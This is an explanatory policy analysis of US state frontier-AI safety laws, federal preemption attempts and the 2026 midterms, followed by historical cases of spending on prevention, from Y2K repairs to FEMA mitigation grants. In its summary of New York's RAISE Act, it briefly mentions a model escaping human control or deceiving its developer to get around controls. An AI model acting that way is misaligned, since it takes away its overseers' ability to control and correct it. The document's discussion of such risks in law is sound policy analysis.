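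Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, told Miller and colleagues that AI safety's resonance with voters would force both parties to be critical of technology by 2028. Politicians may well conclude that AI safety resonates with voters, and this could change how they vote in Congress even if it is wrong. The election showed that candidates could support AI regulation and win, and that many voters would act against AI projects they could see. To show that voters reward protection against a catastrophe, researchers would need races in which two candidates from the same party agreed on data centres and jobs but disagreed on a measure such as pre-release testing, and in which voters knew about the disagreement. Of the three races with candidates who had written AI laws, only the Bores primary ruled out the national swing as an explanation for the result, and it did not rule out any of the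 other explanations.

Concern about AI grew during the year of the midterms, and NDTV Profit links that growth to the data-centre backlash and a series of AI-enabled hacks. The election results therefore don't show how voters would treat a legislator who sought re-election after several calm years.

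## What legislators have enacted, delayed and refused

Legislative votes are more precise evidence than election results of what politicians will accept on AI safety, because a legislator votes on one bill at a time while a voter's single vote covers many issues. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws aimed at catastrophes from frontier models. Several bills of this kind passed by wide margins, but most lost their strictest provisions in the process.

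### A veto and a signature, a year apart

California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious attempt. It would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to remain able to turn their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

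The State Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024, according to California Compute, a website about the state's AI policy. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that the Assembly passed it 49–15 in August. The Assembly has 80 seats, so about 16 members did not vote, and the 49 votes in favor were five short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

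Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

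Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had tailored to win his support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* describes the vote in the legislature as bipartisan. The two bills differed mainly in what the state could do to a developer:

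| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Goes to the attorney general | Goes on the developer's website |
| Independent audit | Required | Only in an earlier version |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Liability for harm | Yes | None beyond existing law |
| New state body | A board to oversee frontier models | None with that role |

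Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, which also covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power and places its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. The objection therefore can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gave a different kind of reason for signing, that the law would help the state monitor and respond to serious incidents. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also presents the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation.

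Newsom could fairly say that he had more evidence when he signed SB 53 than when he vetoed the 2024 bill. His veto message had asked for analysis grounded in science, and he set up a group of experts to provide it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the group recommended transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 contains both. But the experts also recommended independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and legislators removed those before SB 53 passed. The group's advice therefore explains the provisions in SB 53 better than it explains the removal of audits.

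### New York and Illinois follow California

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred companies from releasing unsafe models. It covered companies based on their computing costs rather than their revenue, so it would have applied to many Chinese developers and to well-funded start-ups with few sales. Legislators had removed independent audits and whistleblower protections before passing it.

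Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing nearly the whole text with California's. She said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the bargain that followed. Legislators gave up the ban on unsafe releases and the computing-cost test. In return, they kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and won a new oversight office with broader authority. MultiState (2025) reports that Hochul changes about one in seven of the bills she receives, but few of those changes can have replaced so much of a law.

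The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the act targets "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping human control. California and Illinois use almost the same definition, so legislators in all three states have voted for protection against harms on a scale that AI has not yet caused.

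The public will see developers' safety frameworks, a report on each new frontier model, and, from 2028, a yearly state summary of serious incidents. It will probably see few near misses, because under the act a theft of model weights or a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which apparently injured nobody, would probably have to fit this exception to count.

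Illinois passed its version, SB 315, in 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the House vote was unanimous and only five senators, all Republicans, voted no. Legislators kept the annual independent audit that California and New York had dropped, although TechNet, an industry association, complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

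According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), some disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish safety frameworks or pay for audits until January 2028. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, those fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue, and they are a far smaller share for the leading developers.

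The audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law and its own framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. The audit therefore gives voters limited help in telling useful prevention from waste. If companies make modest promises and keep them, nearly all will pass, and passing will be weak evidence of safety.

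### Audits that nobody has to buy

California's legislators have repeatedly proposed AI audit requirements and then removed them. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists four bills from which such requirements were removed: SB 53, a bill on bias in health care, and two on companion chatbots. As of July 2026, the state had enacted no audit requirement for AI. The committee said this was because legislators were interested in audits but lacked a framework for deciding who may conduct them and by what standards. The committee relied partly on a letter from industry associations, which called the existing supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

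SB 813 would have supplied that framework. Under its June 2026 version, a state commission would have written minimum standards for AI systems, along with more demanding ones that covered whether a developer's precautions were adequate. The Senate passed the bill 31–7, but industry groups objected. TechNet warned of conflicting state rules, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not master every field that uses AI. These may be sound objections to this particular framework. But it is hard to meet a demand for standards first when industry also objects to the state writing them, so the obstacle was probably larger than the missing framework the committee had identified.

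On August 24 legislators removed the commission and the duty to develop standards from the bill, and made clear that no company had to undergo an audit. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed these changes but still called the bill premature. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed it together with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

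Much of the early cost falls on the state. The agency that would run the register estimated in 2025 that it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The June 2026 version of the bill gave the agency until January 2029 to set up the register, according to CalMatters' summary.

| Law | What people will be able to see | When costs begin | What came out along the way |
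|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | 2026 | Annual audits |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, with a yearly summary of incidents | January 2027 | Audits, whistleblower protections, the bar on unsafe releases, the computing-cost test |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California, with summaries of annual audits | January 2027 for some duties, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | The audit survived |
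| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Which auditors the state recognizes | January 2027 for the state's first work; developers pay only if they choose an audit | The commission and the duty to write safety standards |

### Postponement in Europe

The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act. Duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. A law that took effect on July 27, days before that deadline, delayed them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

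Many of the duties that European legislators postponed concern discrimination and faulty decisions, which researchers can count. The delays therefore only partly fit the apparent pattern, in which legislators delayed protection that people would not notice and hurried protection against harms they could picture. Two of the four California bills that lost their audits were meant to protect chatbot users, including children, and Newsom vetoed one of them two weeks after he signed SB 53. Complicated duties and organized opposition can evidently delay or weaken a measure too, so unobservable benefits are not the only cause.

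### Attempts to override the states

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote was a heavy defeat for the technology industry, but some of the 99 senators may not have wanted rules for frontier models. State AI laws also cover fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and a senator may vote to protect states' authority regardless of how states use it.

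President Trump then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A White House plan in March and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July had similar aims. None of these is a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a civil liberties group, believes none can cancel a state law.

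Such pressure may work without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. Colorado might have rewritten the law anyway.

A June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and, in exchange, required large developers to undergo audits twice a year. The audits would have covered the adequacy of a developer's framework as well as compliance, which is more than Illinois requires. The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would still bar states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports.

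Some Republicans also oppose preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants his state to require safety protocols and incident reports. He withdrew his bill in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying of the proposed ban, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle matters such as deepfakes and fraud.

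On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Like the state laws, the accord relies on audits and internal procedures, but it has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment.

### Congress since the midterms

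By the start of December 2026, a month after the elections, Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier models. This is weak evidence of what the new Democratic majorities will do, because they do not take over until January.

Trahan published an outline on November 19 that reverses the FRONTIER Act's approach to the states. The national law would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place, which she calls "floor preemption". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety.

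The bills that moved faster had other purposes. On November 9 the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). After a scandal over Chinese access to Nvidia chips, House leaders of both parties supported adding export limits to the annual defence bill. Voters can see their electricity costs, and a scandal draws attention to a problem. However, quick action was also easier because Congress had worked on both subjects for some time and has to pass a defence bill every year.

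Proposals for the new Congress go much further than the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed. But legislators risk little by proposing a bill, and Trump, who has said he does not want to slow AI down, can veto what Congress passes.

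Legislators may also overestimate what voters asked for, for example by reading the NBC exit poll as a mandate for AI safety. Both Lau and colleagues and Crowell & Moring treat the poll as a finding about AI as well as data centres, though its question seems to have covered only data centres. State legislators seem to make the opposite mistake about disaster preparedness, underestimating what voters want.

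### Certain costs and speculative harms

Opponents of these laws argue that companies will certainly have to pay for lawyers, auditors and delays, while the catastrophes may never happen. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, adds that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. His argument is weaker against the frontier laws, which share a template and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

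The first argument is strongest for the smallest disasters the laws cover. Suppose all developers together spend $50 million a year to comply. If the only harm at stake is a single $1 billion incident, a law has to lower its yearly chance by 5 percentage points to pay for itself. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, a reduction of 0.05 points is enough. Nobody could detect a reduction that small from the record of disasters, so the record can't settle disputes between supporters and opponents over whether a law achieved it.

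The costs of state AI laws are less certain than the argument implies. The CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. If the state laws stay in force, nobody can observe that extra revenue, just as nobody can observe a catastrophe that a safety law prevented.

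A second objection is that legislators should wait until they know more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late.

Waiting yields little evidence about rare events. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that there is a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and that there is no danger. After four years without a catastrophe, the legislator should be only 52% confident that there is no danger. If the danger is real and a law would have halved it, the delay roughly doubled the chance of a catastrophe during those years.

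Opponents can reply that researchers will learn from tests and minor incidents, and that an early law may regulate the wrong thing. Newsom made the second argument against SB 1047's focus on large models. That objection matters most if early laws are hard to undo, and recent cases suggest they are not. The European Union postponed duties in its AI law before they took effect, and Colorado replaced its law within two years. But companies cannot recover the money they had already spent preparing for those rules.

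Laws that require reports partly address the lack of evidence, because they cost relatively little and produce some of the evidence that a stricter law would need. By this reasoning, Newsom's decision to veto SB 1047 and later sign SB 53 was sensible. But the reports will provide little evidence if the definition of an incident excludes most near misses, or if auditors never judge whether a precaution works. Every three months, New York will collect summaries of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models. These might help officials more, but they are confidential.

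### What officials say and how they respond

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Most supported federal oversight of AI. Support was higher among Democrats, but Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials felt poorly informed. State legislators may share these views, but local officials do not vote on laws for frontier models, so the surveys do not show how legislators weigh such views against pressure from companies.

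*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment in which a think tank emailed thousands of US state legislators about AI policy. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did. The result suggests that an account of one failure may get as much attention as a technical report on risk, although following a link does not commit a legislator to vote for anything.

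At the signing of the Illinois law, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that the harms were not theoretical. He cited a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and the use of AI to attack a water utility. Neither case seems to have met the law's definition of a catastrophe. He was using harms that people had seen to justify protection against larger, unseen ones.

Officials' interest also rises and falls. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. She advises preparing policies for the next rise in interest and, in the meantime, proposing ones that also serve other goals. A law that appears just after an incident may therefore reflect years of preparation as well as a sudden change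 of mind.

### Why reports survive and prohibitions do not

Party ideology explains little about the votes in these legislatures. The Illinois House voted unanimously, only one U.S. senator voted to keep the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and Republicans in Utah and Texas have taken up AI safety. The governors who weakened or vetoed bills were Democrats with Democratic legislatures. Ideology may still affect which bills reach a vote, since the three states with frontier AI laws all have Democratic governors.

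Legislators have passed preventive measures, at least when these cost taxpayers almost nothing. This is consistent with the view that voters ignore prevention, which implies that legislators have little reason to pass such measures but also that voters won't punish them for it. Nor does it prove that legislators think the public wants these laws. Some may have voted for SB 1047 expecting Newsom to veto it, which would have let them please the bill's supporters without living with the consequences.

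A governor has to live with a bill's consequences, and would probably take more blame than legislators if a large company moved away. That could explain why legislatures passed stricter bills than Newsom and Hochul would sign. Another possible explanation is that lobbyists find it easier to persuade one governor than a hundred legislators.

Lobbying explains well which provisions were dropped. City & State reports that powerful AI developers won significant changes to SB 53, and Hochul then used the amended bill as her model. The bar on unsafe releases, the liability in SB 1047 and the audits in several bills could all have cost companies a great deal or exposed them to outside judgement. But lobbyists lost the 2025 Senate vote and failed to stop a broad AI law in Connecticut in 2026.

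Legislators may instead prefer measures with visible results. A bill's sponsor can cite a published framework or an audit summary at the next election, but a ban on unsafe releases leaves nothing to show when it works. Lobbying would usually lead to the same choices, since reports are also the cheapest requirement for companies to meet. Audits are one of the few measures that can help distinguish the two explanations, because they produce a document but many companies resist them. Legislators in California and New York dropped audit requirements, which supports the lobbying explanation.

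Illinois's decision to keep the audit is harder to explain. Legislators may have kept it because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which would mean that a measure passes when the largest companies accept it. Anthropic had moved from recommending cautious experiments with outside testing in 2024 to calling for binding tests in 2026. Timing may also have mattered, since Illinois acted several months after California and New York, when models were more capable and legislators had two laws to copy. These changes came at about the same time, so one state's vote is not enough to tell which of them explains the decision.

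The threat of campaign spending makes it even harder to separate lobbying from electoral incentives. Leading the Future promised to punish candidates who backed strict rules, so a legislator who weakened a bill to avoid its attacks would have been responding to both industry pressure and electoral pressure. The law's final text would look the same if the industry's arguments had convinced the legislator.

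## How support fared in other cases of spending against unseen harms

The oldest American law on frontier models dates from September 2025, so it is too early to know whether support for such laws will last through a decade without a visible disaster. Governments have been paying to prevent other unseen harms for much longer. Six examples are the year-2000 computer repairs, ozone protection, pandemic preparedness, Dutch flood defence, American disaster-mitigation grants and counterterrorism. Support lasted for some of these efforts and collapsed for others, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how well the money was spent.

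### Why people praise prevention and resist it

The physician Harvey Fineberg (2013), in *The Paradox of Disease Prevention*, listed a dozen reasons why people celebrate prevention in principle and resist it in practice. Its successes are invisible and undramatic, they may come decades after the effort, and the people it saves are known only as statistics. Other reasons are financial. Whoever pays for prevention often doesn't benefit from it, and some companies lose sales.

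Fineberg also described a double standard in which people expect prevention to save more money than it costs, but expect a treatment only to be worth its price. Suppose that an operation and a vaccination programme each cost $1,000 for every healthy year they add to someone's life, and that neither reduces hospital costs. Few people would call the operation a waste because it didn't save money, but a budget office might reject the vaccinations for that reason.

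Many of these obstacles apply to all six cases, so they can't explain why support lasted in only some of them. Fineberg's remedies are more useful for explaining the difference. They include paying for preventive services, making prevention financially rewarding, and redesigning products and systems so that safety depends less on individual choices.

### The year-2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on January 1, 2000 they might have read the year as 1900. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a Commerce Department estimate that American government and businesses spent about $100 billion on repairs. Other estimates run as high as $225 billion. Federal agencies spent about $8.5 billion, and companies paid most of the rest. According to Slate, worldwide estimates range from $300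 billion to $500 billion.

Managers could track progress on the Year 2000 bug by counting the lines of code programmers had checked. Once 2000 began, people reported hundreds of faults, none of which caused serious disruption. They included late Medicare payments, double-billed credit cards and an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange.

The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, but it had spent nearly two years urging organizations to prepare and was not a neutral judge. Stephen Horn, who led a similar panel in the House, considered companies' own spending independent proof. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports his argument that company boards would never have let their firms squander hundreds of millions of dollars. But a director who feared lawsuits, or feared running the only bank whose computers failed, had good reason to overspend.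 The spending therefore shows that companies took the danger seriously, but not whether they judged it correctly.

Sceptics, including the economist John Quiggin in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), point to countries that spent little and also fared well. In September 1999 the Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Most analysts agree that Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person than the United States. None of the three countries suffered a major failure.

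The Senate Special Committee gave several explanations for this:

- Some of these countries relied less on computers, and outsiders knew little about how automated their power and telephone networks were.
- Late starters did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than observers realized, using tools and lessons from countries that had started early. Some simply set their clocks back.
- Multinational companies repaired their own foreign sites and influenced how well the host countries prepared.
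- Organizations that had run out of time switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby.

Thirty-two countries, including Australia, Brazil and Germany, reported no incidents to the international coordination centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to the Deseret News.

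If late starters borrowed American tools, their good results partly reflect American spending, and a simple comparison between countries understates what that spending achieved. But this explanation also implies that some systems could have been handled more cheaply, since a late repair or a manual fallback was good enough. Forecasts were also badly wrong about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. The evidence is therefore consistent with a real danger on which many organizations spent too much.

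The Senate disbanded its Y2K committee on February 29, 2000. Slate wrote in 2009 that no agency had since investigated whether the money was well spent, and that people remembered the response as an overreaction. The loss of support did little direct harm because the deadline had passed. The repairs left many organizations with newer systems and, often for the first time, an accurate list of the computers they owned.

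### Ozone protection

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the US government expected the treaty to cost the country about $21 billion and to bring more than $3.5 trillion in benefits. Producers and their customers paid most of the cost, and rich countries contributed to a fund that helped poorer ones comply.

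Nobody can identify a person who escaped skin cancer because of the Montreal Protocol, but scientists understand the chemistry well enough to simulate a world without it. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) estimated that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 in that world. Researchers can also measure the banned chemicals in the air and the size of the ozone hole, which opens every southern spring. In 2018 they reported that one of those chemicals, CFC-11, was declining more slowly than it should have been. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

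Governments have tightened the Montreal Protocol several times, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. In 2016 they extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but warm the climate. The US Senate approved that change by 69 votes to 27 in 2022.

Support for the treaty has not depended on public gratitude. *The Prophet's Paradox* describes a critic who cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as an example of exaggeration, a clear case of the preparedness paradox. Such opinions have done the treaty little harm, probably because industry stopped fighting it. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began supporting international limits in 1986 and went on to sell substitutes. A company that has closed its CFC plants gains nothing if the chemicals become legal again.

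### Pandemics and vaccines

American spending on pandemic preparedness has risen after outbreaks and fallen between them. The main federal grant that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, soon after the anthrax attacks, to about $675 million in 2019, according to Trust for America's Health, a public-health advocacy group. That is a cut of 28% before adjusting for inflation. Funding for a separate hospital programme fell by nearly half between 2004 and 2020.

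In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds. In 2016 the Obama administration moved $510 million of the Ebola money to fight Zika, because Congress had not yet agreed on new funds. By early 2018, less than two years before Covid-19 appeared, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was planning to cut back epidemic prevention in 39 of 49 countries as the remaining money ran out.

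Covid killed more than a million Americans, but it did not lead to secure funding either. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. A new Pandemic Fund had raised about $2 billion in total by the end of 2023.

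Britain's official Covid inquiry, quoted in *The Prophet's Paradox*, found that the country's planners had concentrated on dealing with the effects of a disease rather than preventing its spread. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and Britain second, but both suffered heavy losses from Covid. The index mostly counted what countries had, such as laboratories and plans, and could not measure how well their leaders would use them.

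Researchers know much more about what childhood vaccines achieve, because they can run trials and count cases. Before the measles vaccine arrived in 1963, American doctors reported about 500,000 cases a year. Officials declared the disease eliminated from the country in 2000. Support has nonetheless fallen:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who call childhood vaccination "extremely important" (Gallup) | 64% (2001), 58% (2019) | 40% (2024) |
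| Kindergarten children vaccinated against measles (CDC) | 95.2% (2019–20) | 92.5% (2024–25) |

Gallup's figure fell by only 6 points over the first 18 years and then by 18 points in five. It fell mainly among Republicans, from about half in 2019 to 26% in 2024, while Democrats hardly changed. Arguments over Covid vaccines and mandates probably explain this difference. Fading fear of measles among parents who have never seen it can't, because both groups had equally little experience of the disease, and it also fits poorly with such a sudden fall. Vaccination itself fell much less than stated support, perhaps because states require it for school. This fits Fineberg's advice to make prevention depend less on individual decisions.

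### Dutch flood defence

On the night of January 31, 1953, a storm surge broke through dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The engineer Johan van Veen had warned for years that the dikes were too low, but the country was rebuilding after the war and had other priorities. After the flood, the government built the Delta Works, a system of dams and barriers that took more than forty years to complete. The Eastern Scheldt barrier alone cost about €2.5 billion.

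An official commission recommended that defences for the most populous part of the coast should withstand a surge expected once in 10,000 years on average. A person who lives there for 80 years has a 0.8% chance of experiencing a worse one, so very few of the politicians who vote for the last metre of a dike will live to see the sea reach it.

People can see the benefit of the lower part of the same dike more often. The Eastern Scheldt barrier has closed for storms more than twenty times since 1986, and each time people can compare the water levels on its two sides. The level on the sea side is close to what the level inside would have been without the barrier. No AI safety measure allows a similar comparison for a catastrophe. Engineers can also calculate how much land a given surge would flood without the defences, though the damage depends on what people would have built there.

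Near misses have renewed support. In 1995 Dutch authorities evacuated about 250,000 people, fearing that river dikes would fail. The dikes held, and within months parliament passed an emergency law to strengthen them. The government later spent about €2.3 billion on giving the rivers more room.

Public attention seems to matter less to Dutch flood safety funding than it did. *Water Governance in the Netherlands* (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 2014) described an "awareness gap": most Dutch people took flood safety for granted and knew little about who provided it. Even so, a national Delta Fund has supplied more than €1 billion a year, about 0.1% of national income, for flood safety and fresh water since 2013. Regional water boards, some of which date from the Middle Ages, add money from taxes they set themselves.

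### American disaster-mitigation grants

The United States pays for flood walls, tornado shelters and similar projects mainly through FEMA. *Disaster Resilience* (2021), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reports that FEMA committed more than $11 billion to such projects between 2010 and 2018. About 88% of it went through programmes that award grants only after a disaster, so most of the money went to places where a recent disaster had shown the need for it.

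In 2018 Congress tried to make funding for disaster prevention steadier by allowing FEMA to set aside an amount equal to 6% of its estimated spending on certain disaster grants. FEMA used this money to start Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) in 2020, and a 2021 law added $1 billion. Over the first four rounds, states and communities requested $15.7 billion, more than three times what was available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). Local officials evidently wanted prevention projects when the federal government would pay most of the cost.

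On April 4, 2025, FEMA announced it was ending BRIC. It called the programme an example of "waste, fraud and abuse" and said it had become politicized, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025). The decision halted about $3.6 billion of projects and disproportionately affected counties that had voted for Trump, NOTUS reports. Some Republicans objected. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana said on the Senate floor that BRIC protected families and saved taxpayers money, according to the television station KERO.

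FEMA's slowness had made the programme easier to cancel, because few towns had a finished flood wall to defend and many had only paperwork. Even by March 2026, FEMA had formally committed only about $1 billion of the $4.6 billion in projects it had selected.

Twenty states sued FEMA for ending BRIC, its disaster mitigation programme. In December 2025 federal judge Richard Stearns ruled that FEMA had ended it unlawfully. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* reports that he also found it unlawful to redirect the money to disaster relief and to withhold the minimum that the law required for prevention each year. FEMA did not restart BRIC until the judge set deadlines in March 2026. It then offered $1 billion for two years combined. In a statement to NOTUS, FEMA credited Trump with creating BRIC in his first term and called it "even better" now.

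The ruling saved the programme but did not undo the delays. GAO's *DHS Grants* (September 2026) found that the Department of Homeland Security had ended 362 grants worth about $1 billion, nearly all of it FEMA money, and that some mitigation projects were almost a year late. CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* reported that the national backlog had reached $2.2 billion and that some projects could not continue because their costs had doubled. FEMA also had fewer staff. Its former acting head, David Richardson, had arrived with a plan to cut headquarters staff from about 6,000 to no more than 2,000. The push to abolish the agency has since faded, but NPR's *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (2026) reports that parts of it remain understaffed.

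*A School Wants a Tornado Shelter* (Lieberman, 2026) describes a school district in Cuba City, Wisconsin, that first applied for funding for a tornado shelter in 2020. FEMA selected the project in 2022 but revoked the grant in 2025, and the district was still waiting for the money in May 2026. No significant tornado had struck the town in recent years, so the delay had not yet harmed anyone, but six years of local effort had not reduced the risk.

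In their lawsuit, the states cited a National Institute of Building Sciences study, which found that each dollar of mitigation avoids about $6 in later costs. That is less than half of Healy and Malhotra's estimate of $15, but still a large return. The study covers two decades of federal grants, mostly from before BRIC existed, so nobody yet knows whether BRIC's own projects do as well. Relief still receives more money than mitigation. Report's *US approves disaster recovery funding across 48 states* (2026) describes a batch of grants in which FEMA approved more than $1 billion for recovery and $383 million to reduce future risk.

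### Counterterrorism after 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and led to far more spending than any of the other dangers. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2018 that the United States had spent $2.8 trillion on counterterrorism since the attacks, including the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Annual spending peaked at $260 billion in 2008 and was still $175 billion in 2017. Taxpayers covered nearly all of it, though airline passengers also pay a security fee.

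In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart argued that US spending on domestic security after the September 11 attacks was far out of proportion to the danger. They estimated that it was about $75 billion a year higher than before the attacks. They calculated that the increase would be justified only if it stopped more than 1,600 attacks a year, each as destructive as the failed Times Square bombing of 2010 would have been.

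Defenders of the spending can reply that it is meant to prevent a much larger attack, for example with a nuclear weapon. Cutting the yearly chance of a $7.5 trillion attack by one percentage point would be worth $75 billion. As with AI catastrophes, nobody could detect a reduction that small from the record of attacks, so the dispute depends on judgements about what terrorists could have done.

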